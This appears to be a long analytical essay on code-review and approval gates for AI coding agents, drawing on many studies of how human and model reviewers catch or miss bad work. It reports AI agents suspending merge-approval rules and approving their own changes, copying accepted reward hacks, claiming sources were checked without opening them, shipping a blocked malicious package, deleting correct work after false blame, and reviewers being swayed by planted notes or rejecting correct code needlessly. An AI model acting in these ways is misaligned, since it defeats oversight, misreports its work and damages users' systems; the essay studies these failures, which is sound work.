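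This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for small models. It is weaker evidence about review gates, because all three tests measured how a model treats the user it is talking to. A reviewer agent that rejects another agent's patch isn't contradicting the user, who may have asked for a strict review. To connect sycophancy with lenient reviewing, researchers would need to measure the catch rate at each stage of training, which neither study does.

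### Plausible work and inherited context

Reviewers may also approve work because of how it looks. Studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* tested this by giving judges wrong answers containing a single symbol or a stock phrase used to introduce reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. The wide range suggests that this weakness isn't inherent in model judges, though larger judges weren't reliably safer. In another test, researchers trained a model to score well with a judge that graded each step of its reasoning. Rephrasing the trained model's answers erased 43% of its gain in score, which means much of the gain came from how the answers were worded.

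Agents also produce a lot of bad work that looks plausible. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of failures in multi-agent systems triggered no error message and produced an answer that looked reasonable but was unusable. A reviewer that checks only whether the agent finished or whether the answer reads well would approve most of these failures.

A third explanation is that the reviewer inherits the writer's context. Someone who has followed all the reasoning behind a patch may find it hard to judge it afresh, and the same could be true of a model. Khullar and colleagues reported results that fit this explanation, but they didn't identify what inside the model causes the bias.

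Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether reviewing work in a fresh session would help Claude Opus 4.6 find more errors. Song had the model produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, planted five errors in each, and compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a fresh one. A fresh review found 27.1% of the errors, a single review in the original session found 28.3%, and a second review in the original session found 22.7%. The paper's first version reported a clear advantage for fresh reviews over every alternative. After Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified, only the advantage over a second review in the same session held up.

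The result weakens the case for a fresh session as a general fix, but Song's experiment didn't directly repeat Khullar and colleagues' work. Song planted the errors, so the model wasn't judging its own mistakes, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged exactly what they had generated. The reviewer also scored low in every condition. Even without the history of how the work was made, it missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

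Context can also mislead a reviewer that had no part in the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) tools to check an agent's work by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it.

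In 67% to 75% of the Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer, although this correlation was weak, and it was negative for the two open models.

False reports of both success and failure misled these judges, but on four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure misled them more often. A simple lean towards approval does not easily explain this. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues, where false reports of success misled them more. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge may be harder to persuade to disregard a passing test than weaker evidence, or that the models may have seen this widely used benchmark during training.

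In a coding pipeline, the reviewer usually gets its account of the work from the agent that did it, and agents tend to report success. A reviewer that defers to whatever it is told would therefore appear to lean towards approval. The effect is probably weaker than in the experiment, though. The note had more influence when it was attributed to an expert than to another model, and only about half as much when it appeared partway through the agent's record of its work.

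### Missing and superficial checks in multi-agent systems

In studies of judges, the model usually receives one item and a request for a verdict. In multi-agent systems, where several agents divide up a task, the check may never happen. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 records from seven such systems, which ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, among others. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures, and incorrect verification for another 9.1%.

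Many of the checks that did take place were superficial. In one case, agents wrote a chess program, and the verifier checked that the code compiled but didn't run it or check that it followed the rules of chess. This differs from the leniency that Jain and colleagues measured, because the verifier never gathered the evidence that would have justified a rejection. It may also be simpler to fix, since a pipeline can require the verifier to run the program.

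*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models that diagnose faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed attempts and 14% of successful ones. Incorrect verification may have caused many of those failures, but a difficult fault could also cause errors in both the diagnosis and the check.

A dedicated verifier can do much better than automatic approval. The one tested in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) examined finished retail tasks and rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%), along with 16 of 92 correct ones. Its rejections cut the share of all tasks that ended with the agent wrongly reporting success from 57% to 21%.

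*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent filed a report citing four sources with "zero contradictions" without opening any of them. The study relied partly on automated labelling and may have missed some checks, but independent checking was clearly not routine, even with newer models.

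Even when an agent did object, the others could ignore it. In a software release task, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, and the release agent shipped it anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that checks happened only where the system itself enforced them, for example by automatically comparing two results and refusing to continue if they differed.

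## The case that workflows reward approval

An alert and capable approver with no bias towards approval may still approve bad work because rejecting it takes more effort. Approval ends the task, but rejection immediately creates more work, since the author has to revise and the approver has to read the result again. A missed defect tends to surface only weeks later, and is often attributed to whoever requested the change.

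Suppose a thorough reading of a pull request takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of serious defects, 3% of pull requests contain one, and each missed defect takes 40 hours to repair. On average, a thorough reading saves 0.03 × 0.9 × 40 hours, or about 65 minutes, so the company should want it done. But a reviewer who expects to do only a tenth of the repair work saves about six and a half minutes of their own time by spending 30, so skimming is a sensible choice for them.

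Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports survey results that suggest many companies place little responsibility on approvers for how a change behaves. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code-review tool and benefits if readers believe that review is overloaded. Respondents considered a case where one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Asked who is accountable for how the change behaves in production, 48% named the person who requested it and 14% the person who approved it. Approvers may carry more responsibility where a person does the reviewing.

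Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said they track how much text their AI tools process. In organisations that don't track those defects, everyone can see when a pull request is waiting, but nobody counts the defects that a hurried approval let through.

Incentives could also explain why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Rejecting a plan takes a few minutes and may save hours of misdirected work, while rejecting a command interrupts work under way. The argument about blame fits permission prompts less well, though, because a developer who lets an agent delete the wrong folder usually loses their own files.

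### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September.

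Anthropic is an extreme case. In the LeadDev survey, half of respondents said developers open at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests have grown. Reviewsaur, which also sells a review tool, examined 77,949 merged pull requests for *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) and found 40% more code per author than in 2022. The busiest reviewers handled 47% more.

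Even a modest increase in the number of changes can overwhelm a review team. Suppose its reviewers can read 20 changes a day and agents go from submitting 18 a day to 25. The backlog grows by five a day and reaches 100 after four working weeks. The company could hire reviewers or slow the agents down, but both need a manager's decision. Reviewers can keep up immediately, without asking anyone, by spending a fifth less time on each change.

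Surveys and activity records suggest that teams leave work waiting for review and also read it less closely. In the LeadDev survey, 45% named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said review had slowed down, while 25% said it had sped up. Although 82% said that developers still check most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58% said they understand what a change is for without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

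Osmani cites measurements of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review duration rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani attributes the unreviewed merges to reviewers who could not keep up, and warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the findings. The 31.3% is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how many changes were already merged without review.

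None of these figures measures a catch rate. Reviewsaur found that reviewers formally requested changes on only 1 in 23 merged pull requests, but that figure excludes pull requests that never merged, where the firmest rejections would appear.

Many companies have responded by handing review to agents too. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. Verifying flags can lower the false rejection rate, but it can't raise the catch rate because it doesn't cover defects the tool fails to flag.

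AI review may not relieve reviewers much. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. Murphy-Hill also found that some developers take too little responsibility for changes they wrote with AI, which leaves more work for reviewers.

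### A team that chose to wait less

Approving quickly can be a deliberate policy. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product entirely with Codex. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Human review is optional, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, a team loses more by waiting than by correcting mistakes afterwards.

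The argument is sound where someone will notice a defect and can undo it. That is true of an awkward function in an internal product, but not of a leaked password, which can't be taken back. Lopopolo says the same approach would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and warns that the team's results depend on tools it built for this one codebase.

The team also used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor agent-written code. It later gave much of this work to background agents, and people can review most of their fixes in under a minute. The Friday cleanup was one drawback of merging quickly, but a count of merged pull requests would not include that time.

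### Resubmitting work until it passes

Lopopolo's team tells Codex to keep revising a pull request until every reviewer agent approves it. A loop like this continues until the reviewers approve or someone gives up, so nearly every task can end in approval even if each review is strict.

Suppose an agent keeps resubmitting the same bad item to a gate with catch rate *c*. If the verdicts are independent, the gate rejects the item *n* times in a row with probability *c*ⁿ, so the chance that the item passes at least once is 1 − *c*ⁿ. With a catch rate of 90% and five submissions, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To keep the chance to 10% over five submissions, the gate would need a catch rate of 97.9%.

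Verdicts on the same item are rarely independent. A deterministic test gives the same verdict every time. Language models vary more, but they nearly always miss some errors and almost never miss others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each bad item its own probability of being accepted, which makes any two verdicts on an item correlated. The table applies this model to a gate that catches 90% of bad items on average, using Han's illustrative correlation of 0.3.

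| Submissions | Independent verdicts | Correlation of 0.3 | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% | 10% |

Correlation between checks makes resubmission less dangerous, but it also reduces the protection from requiring several approvals. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong and each check misses 30% of the wrong ones. If an answer must pass five independent checks, 0.24% of the approved answers are wrong. If the checks have a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 4.7%.

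Resubmission can also be riskier than the formula suggests. A rejection usually comes with reasons, and an agent may respond by rewording its explanation without fixing the defect. A human reviewer may lose patience. If the catch rate falls from 90% on the first reading to 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on the next four, a bad item has an 85% chance of being approved within five readings.

The calculation changes if the agent produces new work after each rejection. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this case when every attempt faces the same check. Suppose 30% of attempts are bad, and the gate catches 90% of them and never rejects good work. With one attempt per task, the agent delivers good work on 70% of tasks, bad work on 3% and nothing on the rest. With up to five attempts, it delivers good work on 95.8% and bad work on 4.1%. The extra attempts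 are well worth having because bad items make up 4.1% of the approved work in both cases.

Small error rates add up over a long task. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows how to combine them when the agent retries each step until a check accepts it. If 4.1% of accepted steps are wrong and the errors are independent, a 20-step task has a 57% chance of containing at least one wrong step.

Fresh attempts also help less if the agent can't do some of the tasks at all. If it always fails on one task in ten and performs as before on the others, the share of approved work that is bad rises from 5.5% with one attempt to 8.3% with up to five, because each extra attempt at an impossible task gives the gate another chance to approve a wrong answer.

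*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small models, Ornith and Gemma, each answered 72 tasks and tried again only when a public check rejected the first answer. The check accepted 103 first answers, so the models did not retry them, but 26 of these later failed final grading. Another 82 attempts at the rejected tasks produced 18 correct answers and 10 wrong ones that the check accepted. Retrying clearly helped, but about 36% of the newly accepted answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the accepted first answers. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance.

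### The approvals at Bashi AI

Manji's study covers Bashi AI, a London startup that builds a credit-analysis platform. Of the 263 merges in the study, 71 rested only on approvals submitted by an agent. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data. To show that changes were controlled, it chose to require an approval from someone other than the author. From then on, the gate served both to stop bad changes and to produce evidence that someone had approved each one.

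The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji, the technical lead of the three-person engineering team, links 657 of them to agents through explicit markers or by inference. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a GitHub account that also had permission to change the merge rules.

For the first two months, administrators could merge without approval, and usually did. Of 391 merges in that period, excluding routine bot updates, 264 had no prior approval from anyone but the author. On 25 September, an agent session extended the approval requirement to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and nine pull requests merged before the same session restored it.

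The team began working under the rule on 28 September, but agents continued to suspend it. The next day, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during urgent security work the team had logged as an emergency change, a merge script turned enforcement off before each merge and back on afterwards. Manji counts 17 violations of the company's rule between 28 September and 2 October. Reviewers approved 13 of the 17 changes after they were merged and never approved the other four.

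While enforcement was off, the merge script was the only check. On 1 October it recorded four merges as passing because it read a summary status instead of the result of the required test. The test had failed on three of them and hadn't started on the fourth. The merged code may not have been at fault, since the test depended on the date and was also failing on the main codebase that day.

From 3 October enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main codebase had the required approval and a passing test on the exact version merged. For 71 of them, the required approval came from the lead's account, but an agent session had reviewed the change, waited for the tests and submitted the approval. Agents had also marked 57 of these 71 changes as partly their own work. Manji had made the decision for some of these approvals and left others to sessions instructed to review critically, but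 nobody recorded who decided each one.

A person may not have read every line of the other 192 merges either. One engineer used review agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve.

The workflow also made it easy to approve work that still needed a fix. In the two conditional approvals that merged without their fix, an engineer wanted a correction to a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. Approving with a note avoided the blocked merges that requesting changes would have caused.

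Routine updates led to more approvals that involved little review. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone changed the pull request afterwards, and in 29 of those cases the update only brought in recent changes from the main codebase. The same engineer described re-approving unchanged work as "close to zero effort".

The Bashi AI records show that a gate can have a perfect compliance record that reveals little about who judged the work. They don't show that pressure for speed led anyone to approve a bad change, since Manji didn't measure defects. Some figures point towards stricter review after the rule took effect. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests, up from 2.7%, and the median time from opening to merging rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours. Manji warns that other parts of the process changed in the same weeks. Manji also directed the agents and chose which incidents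 to record, so this is one company's account of itself. Manji proposes several remedies, including giving agents their own accounts.

### Agents that copy an approved cheat

An approval can also influence the next piece of work, because agents see what their teammates submitted and what the gate accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

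Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. The cheating rate depended heavily on whether the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't given it and had no earlier work to copy. Coding agents often work under a similar rule, because a pull request usually can't merge until its tests pass.

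Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A wrong approval can therefore increase the share of bad work that later reaches the gate. On problems like these, a gate that catches 90% of cheats would let through cheats from about 0.4% of the agents that saw only honest work and 9.4% of those that saw the accepted cheat.

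Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only its label, and most still copied it when the label read "rejected". When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a reviewer agent read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

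That is far fewer than the 94% who copied an accepted cheat, so rejection had some effect. But other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

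These experiments probably exaggerate how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found cheats spreading between coding agents, though in their tests an earlier Claude model copied far more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Reviewer agents that reduced the number of cheats delivered sometimes rejected genuine solutions too.

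## The case that high approval is earned and rejection has costs

If 3% of an agent's work is bad, a perfect gate approves 97% of the work, and a gate that approves less must be rejecting some good work. On this view, a sound gate should approve nearly everything, and pressuring approvers to reject more can do harm.

The arithmetic supports this view when bad items are rare. With 970 good items and 30 bad ones, as in the earlier two-gate example, raising the false rejection rate by one percentage point blocks about ten more good items, while raising the catch rate by one point stops an average of 0.3 more bad ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed bad item does over 32 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Missing a command that wipes a customer database easily does that much harm, but missing an awkwardly written function doesn't.

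### Whether agents' pull requests deserve approval

Some research suggests that rejection rates overstate how much of agents' work is bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear agent failures. It also cites evidence that developers later modify agents' code less often than human code, although the changes are more often corrections. Code can also stay unmodified because nobody uses it.

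*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Most of the rejections that researchers examined by hand came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicated work, or failing builds and tests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for three of five agents fell between the first and second quarters it studied, perhaps because maturing projects had become stricter. Much of the research uses pull requests from 2025, so it may underrate current agents.

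A high merge rate doesn't prove that the approvals were earned. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. In projects that had merged over 91% of earlier agent pull requests, maintainers accepted 96% of the fixes from OpenAI's Codex. Those fixes may well have been good, but 97% of the merged ones had no third-party review.

### Five models judging correct and buggy programs

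The best evidence that reviewers can be too strict comes from Jin and Chen, who reported in March 2026 how five models judged programs for over 700 programming tasks. Each task had a requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The models saw the requirement and one of the programs, without tests, and had to decide whether the program met the requirement.

Jin and Chen used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation. The third asked for a verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the results for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Each cell shows the false rejection rate, then the catch rate.

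| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 98% | 59% / 100% | 73% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 91% | 23% / 93% | 34% / 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 98% | 34% / 99% | 36% / 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 83% | 87% / 93% | 84% / 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 93% | 31% / 85% | 49% / 95% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when prompted for an explanation and a fix than when prompted only for a verdict. Prompting for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and Mistral Small became more lenient. On MBPP, a larger set of basic programming problems, false rejection rates ranged from 35% to 92% and were higher than on HumanEval for every model and prompt. The models caught between 89% and 100% of the buggy programs in MBPP. They were less reliable on QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects, where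 Mistral Small caught only 60% of the buggy programs under the two shorter prompts.

The extra strictness helped very little. On MBPP, moving from the shortest prompt to the longest led GPT-4o to reject 267 more correct programs and catch about 19 more buggy ones, or about 14 needless rejections per additional catch. Half the programs in the study were buggy. If only 3% had been, the same change would have caused about 450 needless rejections for each extra bug caught.

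Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program but gave an explanation that read as if the program were correct, the reverse of the newer models that name a defect and approve anyway. Even when models correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, they identified the true type of bug in their explanations only 44% to 65% of the time, so a developer who followed one could easily fix the wrong thing.

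Running the code removed many false rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and extra tests that GPT-4o generated. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while no model's catch rate fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Real projects would probably gain less, because the benchmark's tests largely define which programs count as correct.

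The false rejection rates may also be somewhat overstated. Some requirements are ambiguous, and a model could reject the official solution because it follows a different reading from the model's own. Because the models tested are as old as GPT-4o, the rates are also a poor guide to how strict current reviewers are.

### Why the same model can look lenient and strict

These results seem to contradict those of Jain and colleagues, who found that model judges accept most invalid work. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. Like every judge in Jain and colleagues' study, it caught at most 53.5% of the invalid feedback there and rejected at most 16.2% of the valid feedback. On HumanEval, it caught at least 98% of buggy programs and rejected at least 26% of correct ones. A fixed tendency to approve or reject can't produce both results.

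| | Jain and colleagues | Jin and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judged | Comments on a program known to be wrong | A whole program that might be correct |
| How the prompt framed it | Feedback from a teaching assistant | Code for a senior engineer to review |
| What evidence it had | A corrected program and test results | The requirement and the code |
| Which models judged | 14, including GPT-4o | 5, including GPT-4o |

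Differences between the judging tasks probably explain much of the gap. A comment such as "this loop stops too early" can sound right for almost any broken program, and to reject it, a judge must work out what the student meant, what the code does and whether the suggestion would help. In Jin and Chen's study, the model judged the program itself, and if it looked for faults, it could always come up with an input that might make the program fail.

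The prompts also differed in which verdict they encouraged. Jain and colleagues' prompt included a worked example that labelled a comment "valid", while Jin and Chen's longest prompt gave instructions for what to do after a "no" but none for a "yes". Both included a request for reasoning, so such a request doesn't by itself make a model strict.

The difference in evidence is harder to interpret, because Jain and colleagues' judges had test results and a corrected program, which should have helped, yet they missed more. Perhaps the evidence made any criticism of the student's program look plausible by confirming that the program was broken. Jin and Chen's models had no tests to show that a bug they reported didn't exist. The two studies differ in all these ways, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

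In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, judge the same 600 answers to very difficult questions under different prompts. The models could see the reference answers. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the prompt, but the type of error did change. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. With a detailed prompt that included instructions, principles and examples, that share fell to 52.4%, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

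These percentages describe a small number of errors. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 mistakes in 600 answers. At that accuracy, the detailed prompt would reduce wrong acceptances from about 17 to 11 and increase wrong rejections from 4 to 10, so it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also based many of the correct labels on agreement among the judges themselves, which could hide errors that the models share.

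Changing the model shifted the balance of errors by an average of 23 percentage points, slightly more than the 18 points from changing the prompt. On answers where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance. Reducing the amount of reasoning did not significantly change accuracy or leniency.

Prompts therefore seem able to change how strict a reviewer is, though models differ in how strict they are to begin with. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that even minor additions to a prompt, such as a cue about authority or a change of sentiment, systematically skewed how models judged code. A team that rewrites the prompt after measuring its reviewer's catch rate needs to measure again how often the reviewer approves bad code and how often it rejects good code.

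### When a false accusation damages correct work

A false rejection wastes time, and it does further harm if the agent responds by breaking something that worked. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in September on 14 models running in Claude Code, using 365 tasks in six domains. Every scored run began with verifiably correct work, either inherited from an earlier session or built by the agent itself. The agent was then falsely told, in a message or file, that this work had caused a later problem.

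The agent could find records supporting the existing work, but the evidence that would disprove the accusation was in outside systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying events that depended on the work and counting how many failed.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that no replacement existed and that removal would shut down encrypted connections. Three other models given the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

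| Model | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.1% |

Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it. Stronger models often did so despite having evidence that supported the work. Claude Opus 5 had already cited such evidence in nearly three fifths of the runs where it did damage. Agents were less likely to defend work with evidence when they had just built it themselves. This is surprising given self-attribution bias, but a model may rate its own work highly when asked for a score and still give way when someone complains.

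Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by requiring the agent to have new evidence it could check before it undid verified work. Across two models and four agent programs, the share of damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. It fell to 10.8% with a gate that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether these measures also stop agents from fixing real faults.

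The damage can cancel out a gate's benefit. Suppose a gate receives 970 good items and 30 bad ones, and catches 27 of the bad ones. It also rejects a share *f* of the good items, and the agent damages a share *d* of those. If the damaged versions then pass, the gate has turned 970*fd* good items into bad ones. At Claude Sonnet 5's damage rate of 12.5%, the gate does more harm than good once it rejects more than 22% of the good items. At MiniMax-M2.7's rate, the limit is under 5%.

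In Jin and Chen's study, every model exceeded 22% under every prompt. But the calculation probably overstates the danger in ordinary code review, because an agent can usually run the tests and see that its work was fine. It applies better to settings and live services, which an agent often can't test safely.

### Correct criticism that the pipeline ignores

Even a correct rejection achieves little if the agent doesn't act on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) compared two ways of organising reviews on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Both used the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the first, a planner broke down the problem, a solver answered it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back with advice. In the second, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

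| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful criticism that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False warnings that the agents resisted | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer raised fewer false alarms, but the solver usually kept its answer even when the criticism was right. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The design with the separate reviewer solved fewer problems, but a team that measured only the accuracy of the reviewer's warnings would have chosen it.

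When the solver was required to acknowledge each criticism, the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%, and useful criticism changed the answer only 17.5% of the time. The solver could meet the requirement by writing a sentence without changing its answer. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues put the advice directly into the solver's working context, the pipeline solved 86.3% of the problems, still fewer than the group did.

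The two designs differ in more than how they deliver criticism, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The solver that ignored good advice also ignored bad advice, which would have protected it from the false accusations in Mao and colleagues' tasks. A pipeline with an unreliable reviewer may therefore do better if its agents can disagree, but one with a precise reviewer loses most of the benefit of review unless its agents act on the criticism.

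Both review designs still solved more problems than a single agent that could retry after a failure, which solved 78.8%. The group did better than the pipeline with the separate reviewer but generated about 54% more text. Rejection can be worth the extra work on hard problems where many first answers are wrong. On the easiest problems, adding reviewers raised the share solved by at most about two percentage points.

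### Dangerous items that approvers still miss

An agent's good work can justify a high approval rate, but it can't excuse reviewers for missing most of the bad requests. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown.

People can recognise such commands when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Players approved only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. However, they had reason to be suspicious, because the game warned them about threats and about a third of the commands were dangerous. The commands also differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, and people who choose to play a security game may be unusually alert.

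The players' suspicion led them to block safe commands, which is consistent with the case for earned approval. They blocked a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time, and only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than 20% of safe commands. But approvers at work see far fewer threats than the players did, and an agent's long record of good work may lead them to stop looking.

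Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are still reviewing carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing agents, participants readily identified faulty work when the failure was visible, but often missed silent defects while remaining confident in their judgement.

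## Whether reviewers of agent code lose vigilance or gain justified trust

A developer who has reviewed fifty pull requests from a coding agent may well approve the next one more readily than the first. The developer may have learned from the earlier ones that the agent does good work, or may have stopped reading closely. The approval rate would rise in either case.

Reviewers have lost vigilance if they catch a smaller share of bad changes than before, whereas more trust is justified if a smaller share of the agent's changes are bad. Both can happen at once, since a reviewer whose agent has improved has some reason to read less closely. Most of the evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, whose records show who approved, discussed and merged a change but seldom whether the change was any good.

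### Code review before agents

Reviewers didn't always examine human-written code carefully either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2013 in which reviews typically involved few people, a brief discussion and a quick approval. But studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that review helps teams detect defects and awkwardly structured code, and share knowledge of the codebase.

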